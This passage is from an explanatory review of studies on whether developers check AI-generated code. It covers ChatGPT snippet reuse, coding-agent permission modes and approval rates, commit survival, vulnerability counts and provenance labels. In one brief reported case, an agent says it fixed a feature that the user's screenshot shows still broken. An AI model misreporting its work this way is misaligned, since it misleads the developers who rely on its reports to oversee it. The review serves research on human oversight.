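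Das and colleagues also found that developers used the code in 17.7% of the issues with GPT-3.5 conversations and in 5% of those with GPT-4 conversations. They conclude that GPT-4 was no more reliable, but usage rates, like acceptance rates, don't directly measure correctness. Developers may have brought harder problems to GPT-4 or read its answers more critically.

In an earlier study, *Analyzing Developer Use of ChatGPT Generated Code in Open Source GitHub Projects*, Grewal, Lu and colleagues (2024) took 9,610 snippets, from 56 projects, from the DevGPT conversations that developers had linked from commits. They compared each line of a snippet with the lines added to the project and counted a match if the edit distance was at most 2. They found at least part of 3,044 snippets in the projects. For these snippets, the median share of lines that matched was 54%, and 319 appeared in full.

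| Study | What it compared | Some of ChatGPT's code found | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 179 merged pull requests | 116 (65%) | 3 of 89 read by hand |
| Das and colleagues | 360 issues with code changes | 46 (13%) | 21 of 46 |
| Grewal and colleagues | 9,610 snippets linked from commits | 3,044 (32%) | 319 of 3,044 |

The last column of the table measures different things in different studies. Grewal and colleagues allowed small differences within a line, so code copied "in full" may not be verbatim. In their example, a developer took ChatGPT's settings for a virtual machine and reduced the number of processors from 4 to 2. The software still matched every line, so the method counted this as no change, even though the edit may be the best evidence that the developer had read the settings.

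Successive versions can have the opposite effect. If ChatGPT writes a function and then corrects it on request, and the developer pastes the corrected version unchanged, the conversation contains two snippets. The first will match the developer's code only in part, so it will look as if the developer altered it. Grewal and colleagues conclude that developers need to edit ChatGPT's code in the vast majority of cases, but partial matches can also come from earlier versions like this one, or from developers who copied only some of the lines.

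After adding ChatGPT's code to a project, developers changed only 76 of the 3,044 snippets in later commits, nearly always within a day, and the median change was one line. The unchanged snippets had been in their projects for a median of 89 days, which is not long for a bug to be discovered.

*Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025) found that DevGPT contains duplicate conversations and conversations unrelated to software. Grewal and colleagues do not list removing duplicates among their cleaning steps, so they may have counted some snippets more than once. The average project has about 170 snippets, so a few enthusiastic users could also strongly influence the results.

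### Earlier studies of Stack Overflow

Before chatbots, researchers could search for copied code even if the developer hadn't disclosed it, because forum answers were public. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues searched 1,305,820 Android apps from Google Play for 1,161 insecure snippets posted on Stack Overflow. They concluded that the spread of these snippets poses a major danger to Android app security.

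This design starts from snippets with known flaws, so it is more informative about checking than a count of all copied code. If a snippet is still insecure in a published app, any checking the developer did failed to remove the flaw. The developer may still have tested the code. According to the paper, such snippets often work, and an app that doesn't properly verify a server's identity can connect to it without any visible problem.

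Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, examined whether developers credited the Java code they copied, as Stack Overflow's licence required. Between 3.3% and 11.9% of projects, depending on the set, contained a file that referred to Stack Overflow. They estimate that developers credited at most a quarter of the snippets they copied. Almost half of the developers they surveyed admitted copying without credit, and about two thirds did not know the licence terms.

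People also copy code from projects into forum answers. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, looked for answers containing code from open-source projects that had since become outdated or that broke the original licence. One answer contained an old piece of code for Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. A match between an answer and a project therefore does not show which came first, and two projects that share a snippet may both have taken it from a third. A successful test does not rule out outdated code, which may run correctly until it meets a case that the original project has since fixed.

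### Why unchanged code may still have been checked

As with accepted suggestions, a developer who checks copied code and finds nothing wrong has no reason to edit it. Scientists who program seem to do most of this checking alone, since only 2% of the accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* mentioned review by another person.

Colleagues may also check copied code in a pull request. In one case that Ogenrwot and Businge describe, a developer asked ChatGPT for a script to block any pull request with certain labels, and added part of the answer verbatim. Other people could read the script in a pull request before it was merged. In another project, a reviewer asked for simpler logic in a fix for a crash, and 18 of ChatGPT's 39 lines were added. There is a record of that review because the reviewer asked for a change.

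Developers can also do some of their checking in the conversation. Suppose the developer runs `load_settings`, finds that it fails when the file is missing, and gives ChatGPT the error message. She then pastes the corrected version without editing it. Her test appears in the conversation, but the project's history shows only verbatim copying.

Chatbots probably correct their code in only a minority of conversations, because a conversation with a single round leaves no room for a correction. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that 81% of 587,568 conversations consisted of one prompt and one reply. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,547 shared conversations collected from GitHub and found that most had between one and three rounds. Developers who stopped after one reply may still have tested the code and found nothing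 to ask about.

On a forum, other programmers may have already done some of the checking. An answer with many votes has probably helped several people, and comments may point out mistakes. Choosing a highly voted answer is more careful than taking the first one on the page. But the voters did not try the code in the developer's own project, and they may have voted for code that worked without noticing that it was insecure.

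### The bias of studying disclosed copying

The three studies that compare ChatGPT's answers with project code include only developers who posted a link to the conversation. Few developers seem to disclose their use of AI. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) searched more than 250,000 GitHub projects and found 1,292 explicit mentions of AI use in 156 projects. For forum code, by Baltes and Diehl's estimate, a study limited to credited snippets would miss at least three quarters of the copying.

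Developers who disclose their copying may also check code differently from those who don't. Li and colleagues describe shared links as conversations that developers considered worth passing on. Someone who pastes an answer without reading it is less likely to document its source, so the studies may underestimate unchecked copying. But a developer might also post a link because she is unsure of the code and wants a colleague to look at it. The direction of the bias is uncertain, though an underestimate seems more likely for code that goes straight into a project without a pull request.

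Even when developers disclose that code is AI-written, they seldom say whether anyone checked it. *Where Is Self-admitted Code Generated by Large Language Models on GitHub?* (2024) reports that only a minority of comments identifying code as AI-written give details such as whether a person modified it or whether it still needs testing or review.

Das and colleagues had to drop 177 issues because the linked conversations were no longer accessible, and developers may be more likely to delete embarrassing conversations than useful ones. The remaining conversations come from public projects in 2023 and 2024, so their rates of verbatim copying may not hold for company code or newer models. A company that logs both its chatbot and its developers' editors could compare every answer with every paste, without relying on developers to post links.

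## Approvals and discarded code in sessions with coding agents

A coding agent may edit many files for one request, so the developer doesn't accept its work with a single keypress. Depending on the tool and its settings, she may approve each action before the agent takes it, accept the changes as a diff, commit them, or merge them through a pull request. She can check the code at each step, but she can also proceed without checking, and software can take most of these steps for her.

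### How acceptance becomes a setting

Claude Code has several approval levels, which Anthropic calls permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In acceptEdits mode, it can change files in the project folder without asking. Anthropic recommends this mode to developers who would rather review changes afterwards, and choosing it in effect defers the check for a whole session. In plan mode, the developer approves a written plan before the agent edits any code. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the developer, and bypass mode removes nearly all prompts.

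Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and recent versions start interactive sessions in it on all plans unless a setting overrides this. A developer who keeps the default settings approves very little by hand. Other agents have similar options. Cursor's "Run Everything" runs every action automatically, and Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists a switch in Copilot's command-line agent that does the same.

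Approval settings change the acceptance rate. Suppose an agent proposes 200 edits. In Manual mode, the developer answers every prompt and rejects 20 edits, so her acceptance rate is 90%. In acceptEdits mode, the log records all 200 edits as accepted, with the source "config", so her rate is 100%. If an analyst excludes these automatic decisions, no decisions remain to calculate a rate from.

One approval can also cover many edits. If the developer allows edits for the rest of the session, Anthropic's Claude Code logs that choice as "user_temporary" and later edits under the same permission as "config". But when a script or another program runs Claude Code, the later edits are logged as "user_temporary" too, so one decision can appear in the log as dozens. Claude Code separately logs each change of mode, which helps an analyst tell when a developer stopped answering prompts.

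Vendors also differ on what counts as accepting an agent's code. JetBrains counts every line that the user did not discard or roll back. If a developer leaves 300 lines from an agent in place without clicking anything, JetBrains counts 300 accepted lines, Claude Code logs automatic acceptances, and Copilot reports the lines as added but records no acceptance. GitHub leaves its command-line agent out of its dashboard charts. Cursor counts suggested, accepted and rejected diffs, and its sample record has 98 acceptances and 47 rejections, an acceptance rate of 68%.

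Accepted lines may not last long either. Anthropic's total of "lines of code accepted" still includes lines that someone later deletes. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from an analytics vendor, gives the example of an engineer who accepts 200 lines while producing a 10-line pull request.

Developers who use Cursor seem to be dropping the acceptance step quickly. Hyrax (2026) reports from Cursor's usage data that the share of agent-written changes committed without a separate acceptance of the diff rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% by 16 May. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, appears to describe the same rise, but as one from 10% to around 40% of developers, who "no longer personally check the code". The two accounts differ on whether the percentage counts changes or developers. The second also draws too strong a conclusion, because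 a developer who didn't press the accept button may still have run the program or read the diff before committing it.

### How people answer the prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is not enough to show this, since developers who checked every command would have the same rate if 97% of the commands were harmless. Prompts also appear for only a selected subset of commands, because 49.5% of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

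Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also used the result to promote auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, if developers rejected dangerous commands three times as often as these testers did, they would still approve most of them. An approval in this setting is very weak evidence that anyone read the prompt.

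The experiment tested whether people notice an unsafe action, which is different from finding a mistake in code. A developer may let an agent edit a file without reading the approval prompt because she plans to read the file later.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more. Many of these rejections may be ordinary revisions, though, because developers use the same option, "No, keep planning", to turn down a plan and to ask for a change. Asking for a specific change still suggests that the developer read at least part of the plan.

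Developers also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one request and the agent's work on it). Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

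That is plausible, since someone who interrupts must be paying some attention. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they already had enough help. Claude classified these reasons. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed at the start from those who leave early. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when developers had to turn on automatic approval themselves. Now that auto mode is the default, using it is weaker evidence of a developer's confidence in the agent.

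### How much agent code reaches a commit

Approvals and interruptions do not show what happened to the code afterwards, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) followed it as far as the commit. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub projects, with 229,000 prompts and 2 million agent actions. The developers had chosen to install Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session and links it to commits. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

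The researchers sorted sessions by who wrote the committed code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, which the researchers call vibe coding. In 34%, the developer and the agent both contributed, and in 25%, the developer wrote all the code and used the agent for other work, such as explaining code.

To measure how much of the agent's code the developers kept, they replayed every edit the agent made and compared the result with the commit. This gave two ratios:

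coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after its last edit

If an agent writes 80 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, it has written 100 lines, and 80 remain. If the developer commits 60 of those 80, the coding efficiency is 60% and the code survival rate is 75%. The survival rate excludes the 20 lines the agent replaced, so rewriting its own work does not lower it. This rate measures survival only up to the commit, whereas studies of a project's history track lines from the commit onward.

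| Sessions | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate | Lines the agent rewrote | Lines the developer dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with agent-written code | 59.4% | 65.4% | 8.1% | 29.8% |
| Mixed | 55.9% | 62.6% | 9.3% | 31.7% |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 69.9% | 6.2% | 26.7% |

The headline figure, that 59% of agent-written code "survives" into commits, is therefore the coding efficiency, not the code survival rate. The last two columns are shares of everything the agent wrote. The remainder, about 2.7% across all the sessions, is code that developers overwrote themselves. Developers dropped around ten times as much code as they rewrote by hand, so the edit measures that researchers use for inline completions would capture little of what happens to an agent's code.

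A discarded line is better evidence of a decision than a rejected inline completion, which may disappear because the developer kept typing. The developer may have read the line and found it wrong, abandoned a whole approach after one failed run, or deleted a test script she never meant to keep. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most of these lines had not just been moved.

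A line in a commit is weaker evidence, because an agent can write and commit the line before the developer has seen it, and it then counts as code she kept. Git commands, which include committing, were among the most frequent last actions in uninterrupted turns.

Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions and 55.9% in mixed ones. Baumann and colleagues caution that in vibe coding sessions the agent's output may have suited the task better, or developers may have scrutinised it less. The way they grouped the sessions may also contribute to the difference, because a developer who replaces more than a few of the agent's lines with her own moves her session into the mixed group, where her corrections lower the percentage kept.

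Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data to 59.4% in September. Agents may have improved, or developers may have checked less. But the number of projects also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the two figures come from rather different samples.

The percentages cover only the 47.7% of sessions in which the researchers could match code to commits unambiguously. Sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote were not recorded, so the true share of discarded code is probably higher. The sample consists of early adopters working in public, and Entire's own project supplied about 16% of the sessions.

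### Pushback from developers

The conversations show some checking that the line counts don't capture. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, together about half of all turns. Baumann and colleagues define pushback as a correction, a rejection or a report that something does not work. In one session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot of it still broken. The user had clearly checked the result, but an acceptance log would not record that.

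Pushback was about as common in vibe coding as in other sessions, so developers who let the agent write all the code are not necessarily passive. They may be checking what the program does without reading its code. Developers pushed back in 74% of prompts about user interfaces, one of the highest rates for any topic, perhaps because a misplaced button, unlike a missing security check, is visible to anyone.

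The definition of a correction includes changing one's mind about the task, so some pushback is not checking. An AI model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human judgements on whether a prompt was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases, so the figure of one half is approximate.

Interruptions often came when the agent was about to move from planning to editing. The action that ends planning made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. This fits the high rejection rate for plans. Many developers seem to check what an agent intends to do before it writes any code, and a measure that starts once code is written would not count these checks.

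### Vulnerabilities in the committed code

Baumann and colleagues also looked for security flaws that had ended up in committed code. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after a commit. They counted a pattern as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, in a file that the commit had changed.

| Commits | Flaws introduced per 1,000 added lines | Flaws fixed per 1,000 added lines |
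|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced flaws at roughly 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits and 3.2 times the rate of mixed commits. The rate for mixed commits was low even though they also contain agent-written code. Developers who write part of the code themselves may read the agent's part more closely, or they may give agents lower-risk work.

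The comparison does not adjust for the kind of work. Scanner findings are also not proven vulnerabilities. A third of them came from one rule, which flags automation files that refer to outside code by a label the code's owner could later attach to different code. A project can contain many such references without anyone having exploited them.

Large commits could also distort the rates. If the overall rate of 0.13 pools all the lines, vibe-coded commits can have contributed only a few percent of them, because that rate is so close to the human-only rate. If the human-only group included some very large commits with few findings, such as a copied-in library, its rate would be lower than the rate for code people write day to day. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the figure of 3.8 doesn't measure how much less developers checked.

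### Review by colleagues

A pull request adds a second layer of checking, which leaves more evidence than the first because reviewers write comments and ask for changes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this layer at 718 firms, using about 300 million work events from an engineering analytics platform. Firms adopted agents at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

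After firms adopted agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes. The number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

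The requested revisions are the most direct evidence of checking here, because a reviewer usually has to find something to object to before requesting one. They suggest that reviewers were not approving the additional code without checking it. Developers may also have checked less before opening a pull request, which would leave more for colleagues to find, but worse code from the agent would have the same effect. Review time is harder to interpret because a pull request can wait for days before anyone opens it.

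Pull requests are often rejected without explanation, so a rejection is not clear evidence that someone checked the code and found fault with it. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 pull requests that members of open-source projects had closed without merging, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of these pull requests, nobody had explained the rejection.

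The stated reasons for rejection were seldom faults in the code. Of the 545 rejected pull requests from agents, 6 were rejected for introducing bugs or breaking something and 5 for poor design. Far more were rejected because another solution was chosen or because they had become inactive. The agent Devin can close its own pull requests after a period without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32% of its rejections. In those cases, nobody may have looked at the code. Some developers had opened pull requests only to try out an agent and never intended to merge them.

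Merge rates are therefore a poor measure of quality. In the 2025 data that Nakashima and colleagues used, projects merged 85.8% of closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 71.3% from Claude Code and 55.5% from Devin, compared with 82.6% of those from people. Devin closes its inactive pull requests, which lowers its rate because the researchers counted only closed ones.

The merge rate also depends on what happens before a pull request is opened. Cursor reports that in June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, and 67% of those pull requests merged. Among conversations of 12 or more turns, over four fifths led to a pull request, and 59% of those merged. Pull requests from the longer conversations merged less often, but at least 47% of the longer conversations ended in merged code, compared with about 22% of the one-turn conversations. Developers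 may have used the extra turns to correct the agent, or they may have given it larger tasks.

Eight of the rejected pull requests from agents, seven of them from Claude Code, were rejected because they were too large to review, while none of those from people were rejected for that reason. One contributor apologised for the size and promised to split the work into smaller pieces. If a project had merged the same pull request without reading it, it would still have been recorded as a success.

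## Identifying AI-written lines after they are committed

To study what happens to AI-written code after a merge, researchers need its provenance, which is evidence of whether a person or an AI tool wrote each line. Git, the version control system that most projects use, does not record this. Its `git blame` command shows only the last commit that changed each line and who made that commit.

Suppose a developer accepts the function `charge` from an inline completion, pastes `load_settings` from ChatGPT, types a third function herself and commits all three. `git blame` shows her name on every line. If a colleague later reformats the file, his name replaces hers on every line he changes.

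### Logging lines before the commit

One remedy is to record each line's origin when the line is written. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that now belongs to OpenAI, does this for coding agents. After an agent edits a file or runs a command, the extension compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. It counts lines that the developer changes between the agent's runs as human-written, presumably including anything she pastes from a chatbot. When she commits, it attaches a note listing which agent session wrote which lines.

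Git finds these notes by the commit's identifier, but several routine operations replace old commits with new ones. A squash merge, for example, combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Git AI copies its notes to the new commits, with known gaps such as files renamed with `git mv`. Some squash merges and rebases (which replay commits on top of newer code) had also lost notes or credited the wrong author, according to Git AI's release notes. The company says it has fixed those cases.

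Tools also differ on how to label a line that a developer has edited. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposed common format for these records, has a "mixed" category alongside human, AI and unknown. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a VS Code extension that keeps the AI label if the old and new versions of a changed block have a similarity score above 0.75. Renaming or reformatting an agent's code therefore doesn't relabel it as human. But a small bug fix could also score above 0.75, and the label would then hide some of the best evidence that a developer checked the code.

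Anthropic instead matches code after the merge. It compares the lines that a pull request added with what Claude Code wrote in sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing, and code that developers have rewritten by more than 20% is not attributed to Claude Code. Anthropic describes the result as a deliberate underestimate, though text matching could still credit Claude Code with a common line that the developer typed herself.

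### Trailers, accounts and branch names

Researchers outside a company rarely have such logs, so they look for signatures that agents leave in public projects. Some agents add a commit trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Some start their branch names with a prefix such as `codex/`, and some work from bot accounts. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, while pull requests from Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor appear under the developer's account.

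A commit or pull request that carries an AI tool's signature usually did involve AI. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) checked about 400 commits and 400 pull requests that their rules had flagged as AI-assisted. They found 8 clear mistakes and 19 borderline cases among the commits, and 1 mistake among the pull requests.

A missing signature is much weaker evidence. Developers can turn off Claude Code's trailer in its settings, and Robbes and colleagues found one project that automatically removed the labels Codex adds to pull requests. Vendors also change their defaults. In March 2026, VS Code added a setting, off by default, that adds Copilot as a co-author. The Linux news site It's FOSS reports that Microsoft changed the default to "all", the broadest option, in April without a release note. Counts of Copilot trailers could have jumped soon afterwards even if developers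 hadn't changed how they wrote code.

Branch names have a different weakness, because they apply to a whole pull request. If a branch name starts with an agent's prefix, Robbes and colleagues count all the commits by the pull request's author as AI-assisted, although the developer may have written some of them without the agent. After a squash merge, they have to label the combined commit as AI-assisted even if the agent wrote only a small part. Line-level markers would be more precise, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that they are noisy and depend on editor support.

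### Comments and classifiers

A comment such as "written by ChatGPT" stays in the file through squash merges and rebases. But developers have to add it, and the scarcity of explicit mentions on GitHub suggests that few do. The comment also may not show where the AI-written code ends, and it can remain after someone has rewritten that code.

Researchers use classifiers to try to identify AI-written code from its style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the agents' signatures and tested whether classifiers could still recognise the agents' commits. Agents' commits made up 5.9% of the main test. The best classifier found about half of them, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents.

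In a typical 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The classifier would flag about 88 commits, 29 from agents and 59 from people, and miss the other 30 agent commits. Its real performance may be somewhat better, because the researchers had to count unsigned agent commits as human.

Most of the useful clues were in the commit message, not the code. Claude Code's messages typically had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same projects. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits from the same project and month, with messages and changes of similar size, the classifier ranked Claude Code's commit as more likely to be AI-written only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

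Classifiers that examine the code itself do better on whole files than on fragments. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested their classifier on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% as AI-written. They also scored it out of 100, on a measure where labelling every file as human would score between 33 and 40. It scored about 91 on files that unfamiliar models had written from a specification, but only 50 on human-written files in which a model had filled gaps. Accepted inline completions are more like those filled gaps than like whole generated files.

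*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a laboratory study of 28 developers which found that people are also unreliable at recognising AI-written code. When told that code was machine-generated, participants verified it more and repaired it better. A provenance label can therefore affect how developers check code, as well as help researchers study that checking.

### AIDev and its audit

Many studies of coding agents use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories up to 1 August 2025. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 87% of the agent pull requests, and the rest come from Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. AIDev also includes 6,618 human pull requests for comparison.

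The AIDev collection identifies Copilot and Devin by their accounts and several agents by their branch names. *AgenTag* (2026) points out that AIDev can identify Claude Code's pull requests only by the text that Claude Code adds to them. AIDev therefore leaves out pull requests from which developers removed that text.

An agent's signature on a pull request also doesn't prove that the agent wrote all the code, since a developer can add her own commits. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited the agent labels in *Will It Survive?*, a study of how long agent-written code survives. One researcher inspected the commits that changed source files in a random sample of 325 merged agent pull requests. A second person independently labelled 100 of them, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

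| Who made the substantive changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 218 | 67.1% |
| Agent and human | 71 | 21.8% |
| Human only | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

The label is fairly good evidence that an agent took part, since agents made substantive changes in 88.9% of the sampled pull requests. It is less reliable for attributing individual lines, because people made substantive changes in 28% of them. The audit counted pull requests, not lines, so it does not show how much of the code in those with both kinds of changes came from people. It also relied on the visible history and could have missed a developer's edits inside an agent's commit.

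The human label has errors too. Horikawa and colleagues note that 5.0% of the pull requests AIDev labels as human contain explicit agent identifiers. AI code without an identifier would raise the share of mislabeled pull requests by an unknown amount.

### A census of 180 million repositories

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for bot accounts, text in commit messages, tags in authors' names and agents' configuration files. In data up to late 2025, they found 28,154 commits through Claude Code's bot account. Adding signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many.

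They also compared their commit counts with AIDev's pull requests:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus explain that Codex's work usually arrives through squash merges that erase its name from the commits, while Claude Code signs commits directly. Codex would make up most of a study that used only pull requests and barely appear in one that used only commits.

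The zero for Cursor probably reflects the search patterns used. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub searches in October 2025 returned about 206,000 matches for Cursor as a commit's author or co-author.

An agent counts as "silent" in the census if it leaves traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Researchers have to rely on configuration files to detect such agents. In December 2024, Copilot had configuration files in 92,276 projects but left almost no trace in their commits. Copilot's newer coding agent signs its commits, which explains the large figure in the table, but accepted inline completions generally still leave no trace.

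A configuration file shows that someone set up a tool, but not whether anyone used it or which lines it wrote. In the census data to April 2026, 21,078 projects had configuration files for Claude, and 63.6% of these also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. Developers on the other projects may have used Claude without including its signature in their commits, or tried it once and stopped.

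Khosravani and Mockus checked samples from each method by hand. All the bot-account matches were correct, as were 90.5% of the message matches and 86.8% of the name matches in the newest data. Some of the wrong name matches were people called Claude. These checks measure how often a match is right, but not how many AI-written commits the census missed.

### How wrong labels distort a comparison

Suppose AI-written code has 6 defects per 1,000 lines and human code has 4. If 20% of the lines labelled AI are really human, and 20% of those labelled human are really AI, a researcher would measure these rates:

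AI label: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 per 1,000

Human label: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 per 1,000

The gap shrinks from 2 defects to 1.2, so AI-written code appears to have 27% more defects than human code instead of 50% more. In general, if *a* is the share of AI labels that are wrong and *b* is the share of human labels that are wrong,

measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true gap

A larger sample would not correct this, because the same proportion of labels would still be wrong.

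The formula assumes that mislabelled lines have the same defect rate as other lines of their true kind. If developers hid their use of AI mainly when they had been careless, the hidden AI lines might have 12 defects per 1,000. The rate for lines labelled human would then be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, and the two groups would look equally reliable. Studies that count vulnerabilities in files labelled as AI-written face the same problem.

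### Why provenance is not acceptance

Even a perfectly accurate label would show only where a line came from. The *Tracybot* extension changes the status of an agent's code from "proposed" to "accepted" when the code is committed, even if the agent makes the commit. Robbes and colleagues point out that the developer behind an agent's commit may have done almost nothing, read the code closely or edited it heavily.

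Commits also don't record individual suggestions. Suppose a developer sees 100 completions, accepts 30 and deletes 10 of those before committing. The commit contains only the remaining 20, so nobody could calculate her 30% acceptance rate from it. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that AIDev contains data on pull requests and commits but no transcripts of the sessions behind them, so it lacks this information too.

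Code labelled as AI-written may make developers seem less careful than they are. Robbes and colleagues suspect that many developers who want more oversight check the agent's work and then commit it themselves, without the agent's signature. Some of the most carefully checked AI code would then be labelled as human-written.

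## How long AI-written code survives in a repository

Researchers with some evidence of which lines an agent wrote can follow those lines through the project's later commits. A line survives until a commit changes or deletes it. Most of the studies here track code for weeks or months after the merge, while the survival rate in *SWE-chat* covers only the period up to the commit.

Much of the interest in survival comes from reports of rising churn. Rahman and colleagues describe how GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories, examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. GitClear defined churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them, and reported that it rose as AI assistants spread. This led to a fear that AI-written code is disposable, meaning that teams merge it quickly but soon have to rewrite it, and so use the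 time they saved in writing it to maintain it.

GitClear's figures cannot confirm that fear because they do not separate AI-written lines from human ones. Robbes and colleagues point out that GitClear compared code from before and after Copilot's arrival because it had no stronger evidence of which code was AI-written. Churn could have risen over those years for other reasons, such as a larger share of young projects, where code tends to change often. Developers with an assistant might also have more time to revise code they wrote by hand.

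### Birth, modification and censoring

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment. To apply it to code, Rahman and colleagues use three definitions:

- A line's **birth** is the moment its pull request merges into the project's main branch.
- A **modification** is the first later commit on that branch that changes or deletes the line, even if it changes only one character.
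- **Censoring** applies to a line that is still unmodified when the study ends. The researchers know that it lasted at least that long, but not how much longer it will last.

Censoring matters because recent code has had less time to change. Suppose a study follows ten lines. Developers modify two of them on day 10. Two others were merged later, so they are only 20 days old, and still unmodified, when the study ends. Developers modify three of the remaining six on day 30.

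If the researchers drop the two censored lines, three of eight lines survive, or 37.5%. If they assume that the censored lines would have lasted, five of ten survive, or 50%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator avoids both errors by counting each line only for as long as the study observed it:

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*) over every day *tᵢ* up to *t* on which a modification occurred

Here *S*(*t*) is the estimated chance that a line survives past day *t*, *dᵢ* is the number of lines modified on day *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still unmodified and under observation just before that day. On day 10, the factor is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The two censored lines then drop out, which leaves six, so the factor on day 30 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The estimated chance of surviving past day 30 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

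The estimator assumes that censored lines would have changed at the same rate as the others. This may not hold if, for example, the newest lines came from a better model.

Researchers usually compare agent code with human code by estimating a hazard ratio. Suppose developers modify 10 of every 10,000 surviving human-written lines on a given day. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means they modify 8 of every 10,000 surviving agent-written lines on the same day. A ratio below 1 therefore means agent lines last longer than human lines, and a ratio above 1 means they change sooner.

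The ratio compares the rates at which agent and human lines are changed, not how long the lines last or what share of them survive. If the ratio stayed at 0.8 all year and half of the human lines survived, 57% of the agent lines would survive (0.5 to the power of 0.8). Studies also give a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

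### Agent and human code in the same projects

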